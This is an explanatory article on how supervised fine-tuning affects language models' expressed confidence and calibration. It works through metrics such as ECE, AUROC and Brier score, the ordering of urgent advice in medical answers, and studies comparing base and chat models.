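# How supervised fine-tuning teaches language models to state uncertainty and avoid false confidence

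## What pretraining supplies and what supervised fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and stores many facts in its weights. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to reproduce example responses to example prompts, which teaches it to answer a prompt rather than just continue the text. Most released chat models also go through preference or reinforcement learning afterward.

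These stages also determine how confident an answer sounds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites research in which people act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. If a model states right and wrong drug doses in the same tone, the reader can't tell which to check. Pretraining gives the model some of what it needs to signal the difference, and SFT is the first stage that affects how much of that shows in its answers.

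### A base model continues the page

At each position in a training document, the network uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The network that results from a pass through the whole corpus is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

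Pretraining encodes facts in a model's weights because those facts help the model predict text. For example, assigning a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" improves its predictions. The model learns genre for the same reason, since a drug leaflet and a forum thread continue differently after the same opening words.

Pretraining data spans many genres. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that 76.1% of its roughly six trillion pretraining tokens come from web pages in the Common Crawl archive, 13.6% from scientific PDFs, most of the rest from code and mathematics, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, including health, and 24 formats. The formats include comment sections, question-and-answer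 forums, FAQ pages, personal blogs, spam, and "knowledge articles", meaning neutral prose from a moderated or reputable source. Topic and format are nearly independent, so health text probably appears in most of the web's registers.

An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose someone gives a base model the single line "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Each of these is a plausible continuation:

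- "My doctor put me on lisinopril in March and my knee is killing me. Anyone else tried it?" (the rest of a forum post)
- "A. Yes, at any dose. B. Only after meals. C. Only on medical advice. D. Never." (an exam question)
- "Yes, the two are perfectly safe together." (a confident reply, and a wrong one, since ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and blunt some of these drugs)

All of these continuations can appear because the corpus contains text of each kind. Even a continuation that began "Not sure, but I think" would be weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Forum posters write that way, so the phrase may reflect the genre of the page more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

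Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model already contained the fact but lacked the habit of stopping once it had answered.

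Over the last year or two, many developers have added a shorter stage called midtraining, on selected data, between pretraining and SFT. In the Olmo 3 recipe it runs to 100 billion tokens. Nearly 6% of these come from Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions, and about another 6% are instruction data, with requests and answers written as plain text. A base model trained this way will often simply answer a question. But multiple-choice questions are a poor way to teach uncertainty, because the text normally goes on to name one option as correct.

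### How supervised fine-tuning works

SFT uses a dataset of prompts paired with the responses developers want. The dataset for the chat version of Olmo 3 has about 2.15 million prompts from collections covering chat logs, mathematics, code, safety, science and other areas. Other models wrote many of the responses. For example, the team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older collections with new ones from GPT-4.1.

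Software then uses a chat template to convert each pair into one string. The template adds markers that show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. The markers are usually special tokens that do not occur in ordinary text. When the *Olmo 3* team tried adding them in midtraining, the base models began to emit them in their answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer parse the output. The team therefore left the markers out until SFT.

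When someone uses the model, the software ends the input string with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. So a fine-tuned model is still continuing a document, but the document is now a transcript in which an answer always comes next.

Training consists of lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

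$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss in this form and describes SFT as tuning a model to mimic the desired response. As Lambert explains, the main change from the pretraining loss is that the sum leaves out the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers but isn't trained to predict users' questions. Each term turns the probability of the next response token into a penalty. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.22, and one it gave 0.02 has a penalty of 3.9. The loss pushes up the model's raw score for each response token in proportion to one minus that token's probability, so the most surprising tokens get the strongest correction.

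Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour quickly. In a small exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter base model trains on No Robots, a set of about ten thousand human-written examples. At first, its replies wander, echo the question and contain broken role markers. Several hundred training steps later, its replies to the same questions are short and end where they should.

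The loss covers every token in the response, so the model learns how an answer is phrased as well as what it says. In an invented training pair, the prompt asks when a small regional hospital opened, and the response is "It opened in 1911." The loss falls as the model learns the date and as it learns to answer questions of this kind with a flat statement. If the response had been "Probably around 1911, though I am not certain", the same procedure would have taught the model to hedge. The loss doesn't measure whether 1911 is true or whether the base model had any grounds for producing it. The target is the same whether or not the model's pretraining text mentioned the hospital.

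SFT may still be able to teach honest doubt if the examples hedge mainly where the model being trained lacks the fact. The model can then lower its loss by tying the hedge to some internal sign of ignorance, and it may learn that link during training. But someone has to match the hedges to the gaps in that model's knowledge, because the usual sources of responses don't do so. Human annotators write from their own knowledge, and GPT-4.1 writes from what its weights hold, which may include facts the model being trained lacks.

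Researchers disagree about how much SFT changes beyond the style of a model's answers. The LIMA study fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully curated examples, with strong results, and concluded that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, while later training selects a format. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model considerably, but rejects the broader conclusion because later training, especially reinforcement learning, also raises scores on hard reasoning tests. Both sides agree that small sets of examples can change the style of a model's answers, which includes how certain they sound.

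### From knowing a fact to stating doubt about it

Suppose someone asks a model twenty times when the hospital opened, and it answers 1911 eight times and gives six other years across the remaining twelve answers. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it reliably produces the fact without looking anything up. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge. By that standard, this model does not know when the hospital opened.

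The model does have an internal signal of doubt, because its probability is spread over seven different years, which anyone with access to the probabilities could see. An equally ignorant model might lack this signal and put 99% of its probability on a single wrong year.

A model can be uncertain without saying so. "It opened in 1911" expresses no doubt, even if the model's probabilities are spread across many years. An answer can also express too little or too much doubt. "Almost certainly 1911" expresses too little, because the model produces that year 40% of the time. "I have no idea" expresses too much, at least if 1911 is the right year.

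The SFT loss directly trains the wording of the answer, and any change to the model's knowledge or its internal signal of doubt is a side effect. A model can therefore change from blunt to cautious with no change in what it knows, and it can keep a usable signal of doubt that its answers never show.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. One is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. The product shrinks with every extra token, so to compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A low value does not always mean the model lacks knowledge, since it may divide its probability among several correct wordings, or the question may be ambiguous. Another measure is verbalized confidence, which the model states in its text, as in "I am 80% sure". A hedge is a phrase such as "possibly"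 or "very likely" that tells the reader how sure the answer is. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know", and differs from refusing a harmful request. Over-abstention means declining questions the model could have answered correctly.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore scores token probabilities, stated percentages and worded confidence separately. The distinction matters in practice because readers see only the text of an answer.

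### Measuring confidence

The standard measures of calibration require a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. That judgment is easy to make on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but harder for a long reply about a treatment that is right in one sentence and wrong in the next.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence $c$,

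$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c,$$

so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. No test is large enough to check every possible value of $c$, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

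Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the two terms inside the absolute value are the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses ten bins of equal width.

A hypothetical model, Model A, answers ten questions and gets seven right. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and all five are right. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and two of them are right.

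- In the 90% group accuracy is 1.0, so the gap is 0.1.
- In the 60% group accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0.2.
- Each group holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

If Model B gives the same ten answers with 70% confidence in each, all ten fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Model B is perfectly calibrated on this test, but a reader can't tell from its confidence scores which three answers are wrong. With Model A, a reader would know to check the 60% group, which contains all three errors. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns that a model can look well calibrated by ECE if it reports its average accuracy every time.

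Model B lacks discrimination, meaning its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Model A's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or about 0.86. Every pair from Model B is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

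The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

| | Model A (90% or 60%) | Model B (always 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, lower is better | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC, higher is better | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Brier score, lower is better | 0.145 | 0.21 |

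The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which shrinks as the answers in each group get closer to all right or all wrong. These parts are 0.025 and 0.12 for Model A, and 0 and 0.21 for Model B. Lower scores are better, so Model B does worse overall despite its perfect calibration, because it fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which is smallest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $q$, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

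Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of Model A's answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7. The ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.05 because underconfidence on the easy questions cancels part of the overconfidence on the hard ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers seldom justify the bins they choose.

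AUROC, in turn, does not detect errors in the scale of a model's confidence. If Model A halved all its numbers, to 45% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.86 while its ECE rose to 0.325. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC precisely because it ignores scale, since the percentages models state are often off. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking alone less useful in deployment. The importance of scale depends largely on who receives the number. Software can rescale a confidence before acting on it, provided the ranking is sound, but a patient who reads "I am 90% sure" will take the figure as it stands.

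## How example answers teach a model what to put first

Readers judge an answer by its order as well as its hedges and percentages. Whatever comes first looks most important, and some readers stop there. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to order an answer the same way it teaches wording, through examples that the model learns to reproduce.

### Two answers about chest tightness

In an invented case, a 58-year-old has had a tight chest for twenty minutes and asks a chatbot whether it is heartburn. A capable model could write either of these answers:

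- List-first: "Chest tightness has many possible causes, including acid reflux, muscle strain, anxiety and heart problems. Reflux often follows a large meal, and antacids may relieve it. If your symptoms persist, consider seeing a doctor."
- Action-first: "Call emergency services now. Tightness that has lasted twenty minutes could be a heart attack. It could also be heartburn, and nobody can tell which from a description. Only tests such as a heart tracing and blood work would change this advice. Relief from an antacid would not."

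A person having a heart attack could read the list-first answer as far as "acid reflux" and go to look for an antacid. A calibration test that scored each claim separately would find no overconfidence, because every sentence in the answer is true.

The action-first answer is firm about what to do and unsure about the cause. These are compatible, because the right advice depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let $p$ be the chance of a heart attack, and suppose that staying at home with one is $k$ times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. Going has the lower expected cost when

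$$p\,k > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If $k$ is 99, the threshold is 1%, so a model that assigns heartburn a 90% probability would still be right to begin by advising the user to call emergency services.

Most of what separates the two answers requires no new medical knowledge:

| Feature of the action-first answer | Does the model need new medical knowledge? |
|---|---|
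| The emergency call comes first | No, if it already links lasting chest tightness with heart attacks |
| Muscle strain and anxiety drop out | No |
| It admits that a description can't settle the cause | No |
| It names the tests that would change the advice | Only if the model lacks that fact |
| It warns that relief from an antacid proves nothing | Only if the model lacks that fact |
| The model writes such an answer only when the symptoms call for it | It needs enough knowledge to recognize danger in cases it has not seen |

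The last row is the hardest to teach by example because the model needs medical knowledge to tell twenty minutes of tightness from a two-second twinge after lifting a box. It can copy an opening from just a few demonstrations.

### How demonstrations set order, length and caveats

The first word almost entirely determines which of these two answers the model gives. Suppose the base model, given the question in a chat template, assigns "Chest" a probability of 0.40 and "Call" a probability of 0.02. A developer then trains it on an example that begins "Call emergency services". The penalty for "Call" is 3.9. The next words are easy to predict after "Call". If "emergency" has a probability of 0.7 and "services" 0.95, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.05, so most of the correction applies to "Call".

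After enough such examples, "Call" becomes a more likely first word than "Chest". The rest of the answer changes too, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it. A small change in the probabilities for the first word can therefore lead the model to give an instruction instead of a list of causes.

The model learns how long an answer should be in the same way. The marker that ends the assistant's turn is one of the response tokens, so the model learns when to stop by learning to predict that marker like any other token. Training on short examples makes the marker likely to come early, which leaves less room for causes, exceptions and warnings.

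A model learns when to add caveats from its training examples. If every medical example ends with "consult a doctor", the model will learn to write that line whether the question is about a paper cut or chest pain, and readers won't be able to use it to judge risk. To make the opening or the caveat informative, the developer needs contrasting examples. Some should open with advice to call emergency services. Others, about symptoms that seem similar but are harmless, should open with reassurance and describe the signs that would make the problem urgent.

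### Does tuning only select a style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training selects a format. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the later training that makes a model a useful assistant.

Crowd workers compared answers to 300 test prompts and rated those from the researchers' model as good as or better than those from GPT-4, then the strongest model available, 43% of the time. The model's 1,000 training examples had varied prompts but a uniform style. Many of the answers the researchers wrote acknowledged the question before answering it, and preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format improved performance. The researchers' answers averaged 334 tokens, while those from the how-to site wikiHow averaged 1,811.

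The selection rules probably affected how confident the answers sounded, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They took 400 of their examples from highly rated answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and excluded any written in the first person. This removed answers that used "I think" or "I'm not sure", two of the most common ways to express doubt.

The same study also shows the limits of using only a few examples. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples were full or partial refusals of harmful requests, with explanations. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to fail when the harmful intent was implicit. The chest-tightness case is similar because the person asks about heartburn and never mentions an emergency.

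Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their chat versions one token at a time. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the chat model's token was among the base model's top three.

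The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember", which introduced closing reminders. The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that stated facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two of the study's three model pairs included a chat model trained with SFT but no reinforcement learning, and these pairs also showed few large shifts.

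This fits the calculation for "Call" and "Chest", but the averages understate how much a shift can matter. The base model is always given the chat model's words up to that point, so it can predict "services" after "Call emergency" even if it wouldn't have begun with "Call". The average also counts every token equally, so a change to the opening that sends someone to hospital counts the same as a change of conjunction.

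Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior without training, by putting three example answers and a general instruction before each question they gave the base model. On their tests, this matched or beat the SFT version of Mistral 7B. Their examples began by affirming the question, went through a detailed list and ended with a summary and safety disclaimers. A prompt can evidently set the order of an answer, though this order puts the warning last, as the list-first answer does.

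Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives base models only the part of alignment that it classes as superficial. This makes them safe and non-toxic on its tests, but they still trail the fully aligned models on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA gap matters most for false confidence, because the model has to avoid a familiar wrong answer, and changing how it phrases answers is evidently not enough to fully achieve that.

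Part of the dispute comes from vague terms. Critics, including Lambert, take "knowledge and capabilities" to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and on many tasks it doesn't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those terms with a measurable quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

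The measure is the length of the shortest program $P$ that, with access to a model's weights $\theta$, scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program can contain training examples, a small set of weight changes or just a prompt, so the measure puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. The hypothesis then becomes that pretrained models make many hard tasks achievable with short programs.

No procedure can compute the exact minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work. On mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes sometimes gave strong results. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Post-training therefore makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

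By this measure, "if the symptoms could be an emergency, open with what to do" is a program of less than a hundred bytes. It only works with a model that can already recognize emergencies.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) finds a similar division in a one-billion-parameter model. A small amount of SFT on form alone taught the model how to structure an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The paper also cites Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

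The evidence suggests that a few hundred good examples could teach a model to put urgent advice first. But this evidence is indirect, because neither *LIMA* nor the token-shift analysis isolates the effect of SFT on order. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same sentences, with the urgent advice first for one copy and last for the other, and then compare their answers about unfamiliar symptoms.

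### What medical answers leave out

An early medical project, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), shows how much examples can change an answer while the model's weights stay fixed. The team started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that was already instruction-tuned. They trained only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input, and called the result Med-PaLM. Like SFT, this method learned from example answers, in this case 40 written and approved by a panel of five clinicians, but it did not train the whole model.

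Other clinicians then rated answers to 140 consumer health questions without knowing who or what had written them:

| Share of answers rated as | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing important information | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Containing inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Omissions fell by two-thirds. The weights probably already held much of the missing information, since forty examples contain few facts. Incorrect content rose slightly, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that both changes came from longer answers, which cover more but can also contain more errors. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the small rise could be noise.

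More complete answers did not always put the most important information first. In one published example, someone asks how to know whether ear pain is serious. Med-PaLM's answer opens with ear infections and earwax, and mentions facial weakness and other warning signs only near the end.

The clinicians also dropped questions when they felt they could not write an ideal answer, for instance because the information needed was unknown. This is a sensible way to collect good answers, but it removes questions that could have taught the model to say that nobody knows the answer.

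Omission remains the main danger in newer systems. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) describes a test built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The researchers altered details to protect patients and added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale. An error of omission is leaving out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission is recommending one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action judged it severe.

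Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical references made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. For comparison, recommending nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

These figures don't measure how often patients would be injured. The AI grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Most of the cases were puzzling but low-urgency outpatient problems, unlike twenty minutes of chest tightness. Still, a prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models, so some of their omissions came from how they selected what to include rather than from missing knowledge. The same prompt made the clinical search tools worse, probably because their developers had already tailored the tools' instructions.

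The usual measures of confidence don't detect omissions. A model can be perfectly calibrated on every claim it includes and still leave out the one recommendation that matters. Hedging the rest of the answer doesn't help, because the reader still can't see what is missing.

Readers may not use a recommendation even when it appears in the answer. In a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved management plans, but the physicians left out many of its appropriate suggestions. The trial did not vary the position of those suggestions in the model's answers, so it can't show whether putting them earlier would have helped.

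### Grading urgency and uncertainty

The order of information in an answer affects its score on a medical benchmark only if the grading criteria cover order. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians for each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and that GPT-4.1 checked answers against those criteria. The themes include emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists goals that include explaining uncertainty "without overstating confidence" and recognizing when someone needs care.

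Each criterion carries points, which are negative for unsafe or harmful behavior. An invented rubric for the chest-tightness question might be:

- +10 if the first sentence tells the person to call emergency services
- +5 if the answer states that a description can't rule out a heart attack
- +5 if it explains what would change the advice
- −8 if it assures the person that this is heartburn

The score is the points earned divided by the 20 positive points available. The action-first answer gets 100% and the list-first answer gets 0%. If the first criterion accepted emergency advice anywhere in the answer, a model could put it in the last line and still earn all 10 points. A criterion that rewards asking for context needs similar care. Asking about other symptoms is useful for a mild recurring ache, but here a page of questions would delay the emergency call.

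Scoring by criteria also tends to favor long answers, since each extra sentence can earn more points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points and finished at 64.7. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5. OpenAI also ran competing models itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

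On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 after adjustment, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers that test close to its "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models are weak evidence of real improvement. The totals also combine urgency, accuracy, communication and other qualities, so they can't show whether a model has become better at opening with urgent advice. They don't measure calibration either.

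### Committing before reasoning

Putting the conclusion first helps a reader in a hurry, but it can make the model less accurate. A clinician who writes "Call emergency services now" has thought before writing, but the training example contains only the conclusion. If the model has no room to reason before answering, imitating such examples teaches it to state a conclusion immediately. The fixed amount of computation it does for each token may be too little for a hard question.

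Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model begins with a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 17%.

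After opening with a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677 as support. It answered correctly when asked separately whether 13 divides 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims in a fresh session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the first error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

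The accuracy figures make the problem look worse than it is for everyday questions. The team chose hard questions and gave every question in a set the same correct answer, so a model biased toward the wrong answer would fail most of the set. On the prime number questions, a bias toward "No" could explain both the wrong opening and the later rejection of the false factor. A bias toward one answer can't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the models wrongly began with "Yes" and then answered "No" when asked about the supporting claim.

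Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the models' error rates to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, now within the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues propose training on more examples of reasoning before answering, and on examples of admitting and correcting a mistake, but they did not test either.

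Newer reasoning models ease the conflict because they can work through a problem in a long chain of thought before the visible answer, then begin that answer with the conclusion. The 2023 results apply more to models that answer immediately, although an early mistake in a hidden chain of thought could also cause errors in later steps.

The choice of opening matters even more for a model that answers immediately. If it starts with "This is probably heartburn", the sentences that follow may defend that diagnosis. It can instead start with "Call emergency services now", which makes sense whether or not the cause is heartburn, and then admit that the cause is unknown. Such an opening is harder to find when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together. A "yes" or "no" settles the question in one word, so the model needs to work out the answer before writing it.

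## Confidence before and after instruction tuning

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal uncertainty that no single answer shows. Researchers have used this and related tests to compare base models with the chat models built from them. Base models are surprisingly well calibrated. Chat models are usually more accurate but less well calibrated, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss in calibration comes from supervised fine-tuning.

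### What a base model registers without being taught

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), found that on multiple-choice tests, the probabilities a pretrained model gives the letters A to D are often close to the rates at which those letters are right. It also measured confidence by showing models a proposed answer, asking whether it was true, and using the probability of the word "True" as a score, now known as P(True).

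Open questions are harder to score. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, solved this by sampling:

1. They put five example questions and answers in the prompt to set the style of the reply.
2. They sampled 50 answers, drawing each token from the model's unaltered probabilities.
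3. They reduced each answer to a short form and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. For trivia questions, a second language model did the grouping.
4. They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.

If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right 70% of the time across all the questions where that answer has a 70% share.

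The more than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in one word or in a full sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration. A model with under a billion parameters gets far more questions wrong than a large one, but its answers also vary more.

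### Why predicting text produces calibration

These models are calibrated at the level of meaning, although nobody trained them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this calibration follows from the pretraining loss, because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss further.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its favorite answer a 70% share, and suppose that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could shift some probability from every wording of the favorite to the other answers, until the favorite's share is 60%. When the favorite is right, the penalty rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6)$, or 0.154. When it is wrong, the penalty falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.288, if the model scales up all the other answers equally. The average change is

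$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023,$$

so the less confident model has a lower loss. Only a share of exactly 60% leaves nothing more to gain.

In general, let $z$ be a possible answer to question $x$, let $G$ be the largest group of answers, and let $c$ be that group's share. The adjusted model is

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z \in G]}.$$

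The function $\tau(c)$ sets how far to raise or lower the favorite at each level of confidence. Lowering the favorite from 70% to 60% takes a $\tau$ of about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of $\tau$ would lower its average loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and the team offers only partial theoretical support for this. Making Paris-type answers less likely overall may not be easy to learn, because the model writes one token at a time and has to change the probabilities of the very first token. Before writing anything, it therefore needs to estimate how often it would give each type of answer, though it doesn't need to identify the right one.

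The team tested this condition by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on learned to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers to school mathematics problems. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The test needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to guess where a base model's confidence is reliable.

Chain-of-thought reasoning breaks the condition because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem until it has done the working. The same base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the 50 attempts gave it. If 30 attempts agree, for example, the measured confidence is 60%, even when such answers are nearly always right.

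For reasoning models, the timing of a confidence measurement matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares scores taken before and after the chain of thought. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before reasoning, but their scores afterward were the most useful for picking out reliable attempts. For models trained by SFT to imitate a teacher's reasoning, the scores afterward were less useful for separating good attempts from bad ones, possibly because these models tended to produce similar-looking attempts.

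The argument from the loss doesn't rule out false confidence, because pretraining rewards matching the text even when the text is wrong. If most pages repeat a myth, a model can lower its loss by repeating it confidently. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit such myths.

### What changes in a released chat model

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A chat model differs from its base model in both its weights and the chat template around each prompt, so they ran each tuned model with and without the template to separate the two effects. They used the probability of each of the four answer letters as the confidence in that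 option, and computed the ECE over all the options.

| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
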